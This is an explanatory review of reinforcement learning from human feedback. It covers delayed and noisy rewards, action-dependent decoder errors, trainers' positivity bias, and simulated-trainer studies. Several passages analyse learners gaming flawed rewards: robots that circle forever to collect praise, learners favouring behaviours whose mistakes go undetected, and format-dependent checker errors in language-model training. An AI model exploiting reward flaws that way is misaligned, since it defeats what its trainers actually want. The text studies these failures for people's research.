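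An inaccurate density distorts the learned judgements. If the trainer is 0.15 seconds slower than assumed, the randomly acting car learns judgements that are only 68 per cent of their true size. If the trainer is 0.4 seconds slower, none of the credit reaches the right step. Response times also depend on what a person has to judge. Knox and Stone cite a study by William Hockley that measured them for visual searches of different complexity. If a trainer takes longer to judge complicated moves, a single density would be less accurate for those moves.

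Knox and Stone also assume that each press refers to a single action. They admit that this is sometimes false, but expect little harm because the credit is spread over several steps. With 19 trainers, their cars averaged more environment reward over 20 attempts than cars trained by a standard algorithm without a person. They did not compare TAMER with a version without the weighting, so the result doesn't show how much the weighting helped.

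The two traces in the table work like the one in COACH. The trace that starts at the latest step gives half the credit to an action the trainer cannot have reacted to yet. Starting it one step earlier puts 87.5 per cent of the credit inside the window. For ordinary rewards on their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a slower trace that halves every half-second. With the same earlier start, that trace would give 54 per cent of the credit to steps more than 0.6 seconds old. Spreading credit that far back is wasteful if the trainer meant one step, but useful if the trainer was rewarding a whole manoeuvre.

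### Guarantees for learning from late rewards

Theorists measure the effect of delay using regret, the difference between the total reward of the best fixed strategy and the learner's own total. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that this effect depends on whether the rewards are stochastic or adversarial. Stochastic rewards for an action always come from the same distribution, while adversarial rewards can change arbitrarily over time.

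With stochastic rewards, delay adds to the regret. A late reward is still good evidence about the action, but the learner has to act without it until it arrives. The extra regret is at most proportional to the largest number of rewards outstanding at any time, which is three if every reward comes three steps late.

With adversarial rewards, delay multiplies the regret. Joulani and colleagues' method runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, and each copy acts again only after receiving the reward for its previous action. A delay of three steps requires four copies, each handling a quarter of the steps. If the ordinary algorithm's regret after n steps is √n, the four copies together have a regret of 4 × √(n/4) = 2√n, twice as much.

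*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best known regret bounds for bandits, which are problems with several actions but only one state. For K actions and T steps, the adversarial bound is on the order of √(TK) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With a constant delay of three steps, D is 3T, so the second term is about 173 after 10,000 steps and 346 after 40,000. In the stochastic bound, the extra term is K times the largest number of rewards missing at once, or 6 for two actions, regardless of the number of steps. These figures leave out constant factors. A trainer whose standards rise does not fit the stochastic case, so the smaller penalty may not apply to live human feedback.

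A bigger obstacle to applying these results to a trainer's reactions is that Joulani and colleagues assume every late reward has a time stamp showing which action earned it, whereas a key press shows only when the trainer pressed the key. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extended the theory to tasks with many states and found regret of order √(N + D) for N attempts when the learner eventually receives the losses of all actions. If it receives only the losses of its own actions, the paper's general bound rises to (N + D)^(2/3). But both bounds still assume that each late loss can be matched to the attempt that produced it.

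Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*, studied a setting closer to a trainer's unlabelled reactions. The reward for an action arrives in pieces over several later steps, and the learner sees only the sum of the pieces that arrive for each state. Their algorithm works in periods and takes the same action in a given state throughout each period, so most of the late reward for a state belongs to that action. A period ends once the algorithm has taken some action in some state as many times in that period as in all earlier periods combined.

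Only reward that spills over from one period into the next can be credited to the wrong action. If d is the limit on this spillover, the error in an action's estimated reward is at most d times the number of periods in which the action was taken, divided by the number of times it was taken. With d = 3 and an action taken 1,000 times over 10 periods, the error is at most 0.03. The regret caused by delay therefore stops growing with time, although its bound, d(SA)³, rises steeply with the number of states S and actions A.

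This guarantee still requires each piece of reward to be labelled with the state it belongs to. A trainer's button press has no such label, and Mondal and Aggarwal call the fully anonymous case, where these labels are missing, "notoriously difficult to analyze". TAMER avoids the difficulty by assuming a distribution of reaction times. This makes it practical, but it depends on how well that distribution fits the trainer.

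Late observations are a separate problem. If a robot's camera is three steps behind, the robot has to work out where it is now from the last image and its three actions since then. In a corridor of two cells with two actions, this gives 2 × 2³ = 16 combinations to learn about. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, show that if actions have fully predictable effects, the learner can merge all the combinations that imply the same position, and then needs the same order of data as without delay. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, handle random delays by having the learner send a table of actions for different possible arrival times. Neither method helps when the trainer's reaction is late, because the robot then knows where it is but not which action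 the trainer was reacting to.

### Labels that flip at random

Suppose each reaction now reaches the right action, but a decoder turns +1 into −1, or −1 into +1, with probability e. The average recorded value of an action that the trainer always praises is

(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

If labels of +1 and −1 flip at the same rate e for every action, each action's average reward is multiplied by 1 − 2e. This factor is 0.7 if 15 per cent of labels flip and 0.2 if 40 per cent do. Because all the averages shrink by the same factor, the actions keep their order as long as e is below 50 per cent. Above that, the order is reversed.

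A smaller average is harder to distinguish from other random variation, such as changes in the trainer's mood. The number of reactions a learner needs is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the average. If the other variation stays the same, this number grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the decoder's error rate. A task that takes 100 reactions with a perfect decoder takes about 200 at an error rate of 15 per cent and 2,500 at 40 per cent.

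Shrinkage can also change the final behaviour if the designer adds the reactions to an environment reward. In the corridor from the first section, the trained robot in cell 2 values stepping right at 1 and left at 0.81. A trainer with a good reason to call it back gives +1 for stepping left, and the robot adds 0.3 times the reaction to its score for that step. With a perfect decoder, stepping left scores 1.11 and the robot turns back. If the decoder flips 40 per cent of labels, stepping left scores 0.87 on average and the robot carries on to the dock.

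Decoders often make one kind of error more than the other. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, analysed this for language models trained on maths problems, where an automatic checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the checker accepts a fraction ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ₁ of right ones, the average recorded reward is

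(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × R + ρ₀

where R is the true reward. For a policy-gradient method such as COACH, the constant ρ₀ has no effect on average, because it cancels out like the term v(s) in the last section. It matters more for a learner that adds up future rewards in a task that can end. Suppose the sensor in the corridor records a success on 10 per cent of worthless steps and misses 20 per cent of arrivals at the dock. As with the drifting grip in the first section, the false rewards for wandering forever add up to 1, while reaching the dock now earns only 0.8 on average, so the robot does better by never arriving.

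A designer who knows the error rates can correct the reward by subtracting ρ₀ and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. If ρ₀ is 10 per cent and ρ₁ is 20 per cent, a recorded 1 becomes about 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes about −0.14. The corrected reward then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 for a true success and 0 for a worthless step, so the agent no longer gains reward on average by wandering.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, proved that Q-learning with rewards corrected in this way converges to the best policy. When flips are equally likely in both directions, their upper limit on the data needed grows as 1 / (1 − 2e)², in line with the calculation above. The correction removes the bias but does not reduce the data needed. At an error rate of 40 per cent, it turns every label into +5 or −5, so the corrected rewards vary a lot from one reaction to the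 next.

Wang and colleagues assume the error rates are known and the same in every state. Their bound on how much data the learner needs also assumes that it can sample any action in any state on demand, which is impossible when a trainer is watching a robot. When the error rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated rewards for the same action in the same state, but this works only if the true reward never changes. With policy-dependent feedback it does change, so the method could count a trainer's rising standards as decoder errors.

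### False alarms when mistakes are rare

Suppose a decoder flags 80 per cent of a robot's mistakes but also flags 20 per cent of its good actions. If 5 per cent of actions are mistakes, 1,000 actions include 50 mistakes, of which the decoder flags 40. It also flags 190 of the 950 good actions, so only 40 of its 230 flags, or about 17 per cent, are correct.

In a test with equal numbers of good and bad actions, 80 per cent of the same decoder's alarms would be correct. That share drops as the robot improves: when only 1 per cent of actions are bad, fewer than 4 per cent of alarms are correct. A robot that stopped or reversed at every alarm would then mostly be interrupting good actions. For half the alarms to be correct when 5 per cent of actions are bad, the decoder could flag no more than about 4 per cent of good actions.

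Advise would also overestimate the chance that such an alarm is correct. It starts from even odds that an action is right, so with a consistency of 0.8, a single "wrong" label raises its estimate that the action is bad to 80 per cent. The true starting odds that an action is bad are 1 to 19, and each alarm multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The probability that the action is bad is therefore 17 per cent after one alarm, 46 per cent after two for the same action and 77 per cent after three, provided that the decoder's errors are independent.

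A learner that averages over many tries can still identify the bad action, because the bad action sets off an alarm 80 per cent of the time and a good one 20 per cent. This gap stays the same however rare mistakes are. But a robot that seldom takes the bad action collects few examples of it, so the average takes a long time to become reliable.

### Errors that depend on the action

Averaging fails when the decoder makes more errors for one action than for another. Suppose a robot can hand over a cup in two ways. Action A is slow and goes wrong 30 per cent of the time. Action B goes wrong only 10 per cent of the time, but its fast motion startles the trainer, and the decoder often classifies the startle as disapproval. The decoder detects 80 per cent of the mistakes for both actions.

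| | Action A | Action B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tries that go wrong | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Share of good tries that set off a false alarm | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| True alarms per try | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 |
| False alarms per try | 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 |
| All alarms per try | 0.31 | 0.44 |

A learner that is punished for each alarm prefers A, which fails three times as often, because the two actions have different false alarm rates. If both had the same rate, even one as high as 40 per cent, A would set off 0.52 alarms per try and B 0.44, and the learner would correctly choose B. With A's rate at 10 per cent, the learner wrongly prefers A once B's rate exceeds about 26 per cent.

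More data corrects for random flips because the recorded averages settle in the right order. Here they settle in the wrong order, at 0.31 and 0.44 alarms per try. After 25 tries of each action, the chance that A, the worse action, has the better record is roughly 83 per cent. It rises to 97 per cent after 100 tries, and after 1,000 the wrong ranking is almost certain. The effect can also favour actions whose mistakes are hard to detect. If a third way of handing over the cup goes wrong half the time but the decoder detects only 20 per cent of its mistakes, it will produce just 0.15 alarms per try at A's false alarm rate. A learner that tries many behaviours will settle on this one, without any intent to deceive.

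Applying the same correction to both actions doesn't help, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another leaves their order unchanged. The designer has to correct each action with its own error rates. For A, this gives (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.30, and for B (0.44 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 0.10, the true failure rates. But the learner cannot work out these error rates from the alarms alone. An alarm rate of 0.44 could equally come from an action that fails 10 per cent of the time with many false alarms or one that fails 49 per cent of the time with few. Wang and colleagues cite a general proof by Everitt and colleagues that any learner can be misled if nothing is known about how its rewards are corrupted. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to check a sample of tries by other means, such as looking at whether the cup arrived.

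Cai and colleagues express the remaining bias as the covariance between the checker's errors and the direction in which each answer pushes the policy. This covariance is zero if the errors are unrelated to how the model writes its answers. If a certain phrase or format both causes the checker to err and becomes more likely with training, the bias remains no matter how many answers the model produces.

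Another experiment varied the checker's error rate with the format of the answer. The checker rejected 5 per cent of right answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others, and accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers in every format. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3 per cent on six sets of maths problems. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered this to 17.6 per cent, while two versions of the correction raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent.

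This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the choice between A and B. Even in the worst format, the checker accepted 55 per cent of right answers and only 20 per cent of wrong ones, so a right answer always earned more on average. The corrected runs also scaled the rewards differently, because the usual scaling would have cancelled the correction, and some of the gain may come from the different scaling.

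## How people give feedback when they train a machine

A learner receives only the reactions that its trainer chooses to give, even with a perfect sensor and no delay. TAMER, Advise and COACH all treat these reactions as judgments of what the learner has just done. But researchers have observed that untrained people also use rewards to give hints and encouragement, and that they change their habits as they get to know the learner.

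### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake. The robot could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, pick objects up, put them down and use them on each other. It had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could teach it only through rewards between −1 and 1, which they sent by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The robot learned with Q-learning, which ignored the clicks and treated every reward as a judgement on the whole situation. All but one of the participants succeeded.

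The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many participants used them as hints. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the robot faced the shelf. Leaving these objects there was not part of any correct sequence, so the participants must have meant "use this next". Eight participants gave less than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had used last.

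A learner that treats every reward as feedback on past actions credits such a hint to the wrong action. Suppose the robot has just picked up the spoon too early, and the trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "take this instead". Q-learning then raises the value of picking up the spoon. A model of reaction times like TAMER's can't correct this error, because the trainer is rewarding an action that hasn't happened yet.

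Participants also gave more praise than punishment, with 69.8 per cent of their rewards positive on average. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial idea that people gave more praise because the robot improved. People may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said in interviews that they believed it would learn better from praise. The robot also showed no immediate reaction to punishment, so people may have felt ignored and stopped punishing it.

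The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although earlier work had led Thomaz and colleagues to expect a fall as the novelty wore off. It averaged 0.77 over whole sessions. Participants said they had come to realise that their rewards helped even when the robot didn't respond at once. Many stopped clicking on objects because they concluded, correctly, that it made no difference. Participants' pay of 5 to 10 dollars depended on how well the robot baked, which gave them a reason to keep going. People training a robot at home might lose interest sooner.

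### Positivity bias depends on the learner

Trainers also gave more praise than criticism in the Tetris and Mountain Car records that Knox and Stone reviewed. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines a game mostly gave praise, so this preference, known as positivity bias, is not just a response to good performance.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) then tested how this bias interacts with the discount factor γ. They recruited people online to train a simulated robot in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, predicts the trainer's reactions as TAMER does, but then plans ahead to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Each person trained a robot with one of five discount factors from 0 to 1.

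| Task and learner | Trainers | Gave more praise than punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen robot, first quarter of training | 18 | 16 |
| Tetris and Mountain Car with TAMER | 46 | 45 |
| Maze, γ = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Maze, γ = 0.7 | 8 | 5 |
| Maze, γ = 0.99 or 1 | 14 | fewer than half |

Two research groups thus found a bias towards praise across four tasks, which makes it the best-replicated pattern in how trainers behave. But most trainers punished more than they praised when the robot planned far ahead, so the bias is not fixed and a designer could not correct it by subtracting a constant. One person, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. This fits the second explanation from the kitchen study, that people use the signal that seems to get a response. However, the groups in the maze were small,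 and the comment came from a single trainer.

### Why praise can stop a robot from finishing

A learner that plans ahead can earn more by going in circles than by finishing its task, as the shuttling robot in the corridor did. This can happen even when the trainer strongly prefers the right route. Suppose the trainer gives 1 for each of the five steps to the goal and a careless 0.1 for each step in a circle. With γ = 0.99, circling forever has a return of

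0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Walking to the goal has a return of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

After that, the task ends and the rewards stop, so the learner does better by never finishing. The table shows how this depends on the discount factor. Its last column is for a version in which the robot goes straight back to the start each time it reaches the goal and keeps earning rewards.

| Discount factor | Circling forever | Five steps, then the task ends | Five steps, then the task restarts |
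| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 4.9 | 100 |

If the task ends at the goal, circling becomes the better choice once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.98. Early designers mostly used much lower values, such as 0.75 for the kitchen robot and between 0.7 and 0.9 for most similar projects. Values below 0.9 are rare, however, when a program computes the reward.

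Generous trainers are especially likely to create the problem. If the trainer adds 0.1 to the reward at every step, whatever the robot does, then at γ = 0.99 the return from walking to the goal rises by only about 0.5, while the return from circling rises by 10.

The same effect appeared in the maze with live trainers. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots reached the goal five times, the most the session allowed. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received more praise relative to punishment than all the robots that did. This would be hard to explain if praise simply followed good performance.

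Knox and Stone then found at least one loop with a positive total reward in 35 of the 42 reward models that the robots had learned from their trainers. With any of these 35 models, a robot with γ = 1 would never have finished. Even half of the trainers who punished more than they praised had created such a loop. The seven trainers without one had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment, which was much more punishment than most people gave.

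### Remedies and where they fail

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor, such as the 0 that TAMER uses. But the trainer then has to teach the right action in every cell, because the robot doesn't learn that the goal is worth reaching.

Another option is to make every reward negative. At −1 a step and γ = 0.99, circling forever has a return of −100 and reaching the goal in five steps has a return of −4.9, so the robot heads for the goal. This fails if the task can also end badly. With a pit two steps away, falling in has a return of −1.99, so the robot would choose the pit over the goal. Knox and Stone rejected this remedy because the trainer can no longer decide which endings are good.

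The remedy they tested in most detail was restarting the task, as in the last column of the table. Walking to the goal again and again earns 1 at every step, so its return at γ = 0.99 is 100, against 10 for circling. Adding the same extra reward to every step no longer changes which return is higher, because both behaviours now go on forever and an extra 0.1 a step adds 10 to each. The route to the goal must still earn more per step than any loop, so a trainer who praises a detour too warmly can still teach the robot the wrong behaviour.

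In the restarting version of the maze, with 107 trainers, robots did about equally well at all discount factors below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99. The far-sighted robots trained at that value had also learned something about the goal itself. Eighteen of the 19 that were trained successfully could reach the goal from all ten cells off the best route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, 9 of the 19 still reached the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The robots may have had different amounts of practice in the cells off the route, which could partly explain the result from those cells.

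This success depended on the maze being small. VI-TAMER recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times during each step. This is impossible in a large task, so most algorithms mainly update the states close to where the learner is. With a version of VI-TAMER that did this, the robot first reached the goal after 272 steps on average, compared with 93 for the original.

Knox and Stone suspect that positivity bias caused the slowdown. Cells that the robot hasn't visited keep their starting value of 0, while praise raises the values of familiar cells, so the robot keeps going back to them. It can't learn that the goal is worth reaching until it gets there. Higher starting values would make it explore more, but while exploring it would repeat many actions the trainer had just punished, which Knox and Stone expected to frustrate people. With this version of the algorithm, restarting the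 task made no clear difference to overall performance.

Knox and Stone also added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. When the task ended at either place, more robots reached the goal ten times with the weaker planner than with the better one. They attributed this to the weaker planner being less likely to find the loops. So if the reward is misleading, a learner that is worse at maximising it can do better at the task. They recommended a low discount factor for practical applications and left planning ahead from human reward in complex tasks as an open problem.

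### Rewards as incentives or as messages

The loop problem arises because the learner treats praise as something to collect. Psychologists distinguish two theories of how people teach with rewards and punishments. In the incentive theory, the teacher wants the learner to seek the reward, so good behaviour has to bring the most reward overall. In the communication theory, a reward is a message, such as "yes, that's right", and both sides recognise it as a message. Once the learner has understood it, it gains nothing by making the teacher repeat it.

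The hints in the kitchen fit the communication theory better. Praise for an empty bowl makes little sense as a reward, since the robot hasn't done anything with the bowl, but it makes sense as a way to point the robot towards it. The loops in the maze also fit the theory. Someone who praises every step towards the goal is communicating consistently, even if a learner that treats the praise as reward can collect more of it by going in circles.

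The loops alone don't show whether people mean rewards as incentives, because a trainer who does could easily create a loop by accident. To avoid this, the trainer would have to track the total reward along every circular path through 30 cells. The trainers who turned to punishment when praise failed were also adjusting their rewards to the robot's behaviour, as people would if they meant them as incentives.

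The choice of algorithm depends partly on whether people use feedback to reward the machine or to communicate what they want. Q-learning treats feedback as reward and adds it up over time. TAMER and Advise don't add it up, which is closer to treating it as communication, but neither can detect when feedback is meant as a hint about the next action.

### Feedback from a community

Laboratory trainers have a clear task and usually only one learner to watch. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues tried a less controlled setting in *Cobot* (2001). Cobot was a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where it acted on its own initiative and learned from users' rewards and punishments. In five months it received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users.

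This comes to about 12 per user, or 21 a day from the whole community. At the average rate in the kitchen study, one trainer would give 12 rewards over about 16 actions. A learner in a community can therefore collect thousands of reactions but get little information about what any one person wants.

Combining different people's reactions is risky if they express themselves differently. LambdaMOO had a popular command for "zapping" another character with static electricity. Some users regarded a zap as a friendly greeting, like a playful punch, while for others it expressed extreme displeasure. A program that gave every zap the same value would score one group's zaps wrongly, and more data from both groups would not correct the mistake. The designer could have the program learn each user's habits separately, but it would then have only about 12 rewards per person to learn from.

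### Boredom and changing standards

A trainer's standards can also change over time. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, observed that trainers usually have a range of behaviour they consider good enough. They suggested that this range widens when trainers get bored and narrows when the learner does better than expected. A bored trainer might therefore praise actions they used to punish, while a trainer who has become more demanding might punish actions they used to praise.

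They had not tested this idea. The dog-training experiment behind COACH later supported the part about rising standards, but boredom is harder to study, partly because researchers exclude some trainers from their data. In the maze experiments, Knox and Stone excluded anyone who gave fewer than two reactions per 100 steps, which they regarded as not following the instructions. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it removes the trainers who had lost the most interest.

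### More feedback does not guarantee better learning

If trainers lose interest, a designer can try to win back their attention. Knox, Glass and colleagues studied this in *How humans teach agents* (2012), with students who trained a TAMER program to play Tetris. In one experiment, 27 people knew that the program was learning from them, while 30 believed they were only criticising a recording. This difference in role had little effect on how often people gave feedback or how well the program learned, although the researchers' main expectation was that teachers would give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well.

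This is mildly reassuring for studies that collect judgements on recordings, such as the Pac-Man study of Advise. But a comparison of 57 people could miss a small difference, and Knox and colleagues note that the learning algorithm may have been robust to changes in the feedback.

In another experiment, the program chose moves it rated as worse whenever the trainer's feedback became less frequent. Trainers gave more feedback overall, but the effect on the program's learning was unclear. Bad moves may attract attention, but they also lose points and give the trainer worse play to react to.

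Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), tried giving trainers more information. They asked people to train a Tetris program online as often as they liked over seven days. One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar chart of how many lines the program cleared in each game, and a third also saw a chart of how uncertain the program was about each move. The analysis covered 51 people.

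| Extra display | Trainers | Training steps | Feedback given | Lines per game after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | baseline | baseline | 927 |
| Lines cleared | 16 | 565% more | 165% more | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 274% more | 390% more | 645 |

Both displays increased the amount of feedback, but the group that gave the most had the worst average score. The differences in score were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. The increase in feedback is better established. The group that saw the lines cleared gave more feedback because they trained for longer. They trained for more than six times as many steps as the group without a display but, going by the averages, gave only about 40 per cent as much feedback per step.

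Li and colleagues think that people tried to improve whatever the display measured. The uncertainty chart showed how different the current board was from the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. Pressing any feedback key therefore lowered the uncertainty shown for similar boards, whether or not the feedback was correct. People who saw this chart gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many shapes that Li and colleagues thought would not help the program learn. Some people in this group concentrated their feedback on fewer kinds of board, and their programs played better.

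## Tests with simulated trainers

It is hard to tell which of a live trainer's habits help or harm learning, because someone who reacts late may also be bored, generous or mistaken, and nobody trains two learners in exactly the same way. Researchers therefore often use a simulated trainer, a program that gives feedback by a fixed rule. They can delay its feedback by one step, or make a tenth of its labels wrong, and leave everything else unchanged.

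The simulated trainers in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) have settings for accuracy and availability, which is the probability that the trainer gives advice when it has the chance. For example, a trainer with an accuracy of 0.8 and an availability of 0.5 that has 100 chances to advise will give good advice about 40 times, bad advice about 10 times and no advice about 50 times.

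A program can also repeat the training as often as needed. Learning with neural networks depends heavily on random starting conditions, so a fair comparison averages many runs. Researchers also know a simulated trainer's exact reward function, so they can measure how well the learner maximizes it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that this is difficult with a person, whose reward function researchers cannot observe directly.

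### DQN-TAMER in a maze and a taxi

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, objected that earlier experiments had sometimes assumed perfect trainers, who gave exact scores immediately, at every step and for as long as the learner needed them. They programmed a trainer with four limitations:

- It gave only labels of +1 or −1.
- Each label came 0, 1 or 2 steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.
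- At some steps it gave no label.
- In some tests it stopped for good after 30 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task.

In the maze task, the learner had to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid from five steps away. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for each step. The trainer gave +1 if a step reduced the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns, and −1 if it did not. This rule ignores walls, so the trainer gave −1 for a step away from the goal even when a wall made a detour necessary.

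In the taxi task, the learner had to pick up a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and drive them to a destination. Before the pick-up, the trainer judged each step by the distance to the passenger, and afterwards by the distance to the destination. The right direction from a cell therefore depended on whether the passenger was on board.

DQN-TAMER learns two functions separately. Q̂(s, a) estimates the long-term environment reward with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a neural network that learns by Q-learning. Ĥ(s, a) predicts the trainer's label with Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network. Apart from occasional random moves, the learner takes the action with the highest value of

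Q̂(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)

The weight β starts at 1, and the learner multiplies it by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. Suppose the learner has learned from mistimed labels to predict +0.6 for going left and −0.4 for going right, and from the environment reward that left is worth 0.5 and right 0.7. At the start, left totals 1.1 and right 0.3, so the learner goes left. After about 16,000 steps, β falls below 0.2 and the learner goes right. The influence of good advice fades as well, but by then the learner should have reached the goal often enough for Q̂ to be reliable.

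Arakawa and colleagues didn't give DQN-TAMER the true delay probabilities, because nobody would know them for a real person. Instead, it treated delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps as equally likely, spreading each label evenly over the current step and the two before it. The table shows where the credit for a label ends up on average, both for DQN-TAMER and for a learner that ignores delay.

| Step that gets the credit | Learner that ignores delay | DQN-TAMER |
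| --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps before the one the trainer judged | 0% | 10% |
| One step before | 0% | 30% |
| The step the trainer judged | 30% | 33% |
| One step after | 60% | 23% |
| Two steps after | 10% | 3% |

If the learner ignores delay, the step after the judged one gets twice as much credit as the judged step. If the learner splits the credit for each signal into equal thirds, the judged step gets slightly more than any other step.

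Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with Deep TAMER, with a DQN that had no trainer, and with a DQN that added each label directly to the environment reward. They averaged 30 runs for each test, leaving out extreme results. Adding the labels to the reward made the DQN learn better in the maze when the labels came without delay, but when they were delayed, it did about as well as the DQN with no trainer.

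However, DQN-TAMER accounted for delay and kept the trainer's labels separate from the environment reward, while the DQN that added labels to its reward did neither. The comparison therefore doesn't show which difference mattered more. Testing a DQN that spread each label over three steps before adding it to the reward would have helped to answer this.

All the algorithms learned more slowly when labels were rare, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly because it had nothing else to learn from. When the trainer stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment reward and did best of the four. This happened in the taxi task and in two versions of the maze, one where the learner knew its coordinates and a harder one where it saw only the eight squares around it.

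### A robot car that learned from faces

Arakawa and colleagues also used DQN-TAMER on a small robot car in a physical maze, this time with a real person as the trainer. A camera recorded the person's face, and a neural network sorted the expressions into eight categories. A happy face counted as +1, and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, frightened or sad face counted as −1. The network confused positive and negative expressions about 15 per cent of the time.

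The car reportedly learned to find its way through the maze despite these errors. This is plausible if the errors were random, because random flips at that rate only slow learning down.

The demonstration showed that a camera, a face classifier and a learning algorithm can work together on a real robot, but not how much the trainer's facial expressions helped. Arakawa and colleagues did not compare the car with one that learned without a trainer. DQN-TAMER can learn a maze from the environment reward alone, so the car might have succeeded without the expressions. The paper also doesn't report the number of trainers, a learning curve, or whether the classifier made more errors after some moves than after others. Errors that depend on the move would be more harmful than random ones.

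### Teachers with one flaw at a time

The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* compare two short clips of a robot and choose the better one. Delay isn't a problem with clips, but wrong choices mislead the learner just as wrong labels do. Lee and colleagues started with a teacher that always chooses the clip with more environment reward, then changed one aspect of its behavior at a time.

| Teacher | How it differs from a perfect one |
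| --- | --- |
| Stochastic | Often errs on close calls: it chooses the better clip 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 99% if they differ by 5 |
| Mistaken | Chooses the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip count for about 65% of the total |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Calls a tie if the clips are about equally good |

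They tested two algorithms with each teacher on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms performed well despite skipped questions and ties, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. In the task with a four-legged robot, skipping questions or calling ties even worked better than always choosing the better clip. A standard remedy, which treats every answer as only 95 per cent certain, hardly helped against the mistaken teacher.

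### Feedback that is always wrong in the same places

A person who misunderstands part of a task will make the same mistake every time that part comes up. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, give the example of a teacher who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend, and so gives inaccurate feedback near the arm's limits and accurate feedback elsewhere.

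In one set of simulations, a learner had to put four objects into one bin and two into another. The simulated trainer was right in a fixed share of the states and wrong in the rest, and this share varied between simulations from none to all of the states.

Their algorithm, REPaIR, checks the trainer's labels against the environment reward. For each label on an action in a state, it records the highest total reward of any episode in which that label occurred. Suppose these totals range from −110 to 90, and the best episode in which the trainer praised a certain action earned 40. The trust in that praise is then

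(40 + 110) / (90 + 110) = 0.75

For a "wrong" label, the trust is 1 minus this fraction. REPaIR keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and ignores the others, so it can learn from a trainer who is consistently wrong.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to Advise and to two combinations of TAMER with an environment reward. One combination follows the trainer's predicted preference with a set probability, and the other adds a weighted prediction to the action values. All three algorithms need a setting for how much to trust the trainer, which a designer usually has to guess. So the researchers compared REPaIR, at a single trust setting, with each plain algorithm at ten different settings, and averaged 30 runs for each. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons REPaIR did significantly better or worse.

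| States with correct feedback | Advise | TAMER, set probability | TAMER, weighted prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 better, 4 worse | 7 better, 2 worse | 7 better, 2 worse |
| 40% | 10 better, 0 worse | 8 better, 0 worse | 10 better, 0 worse |
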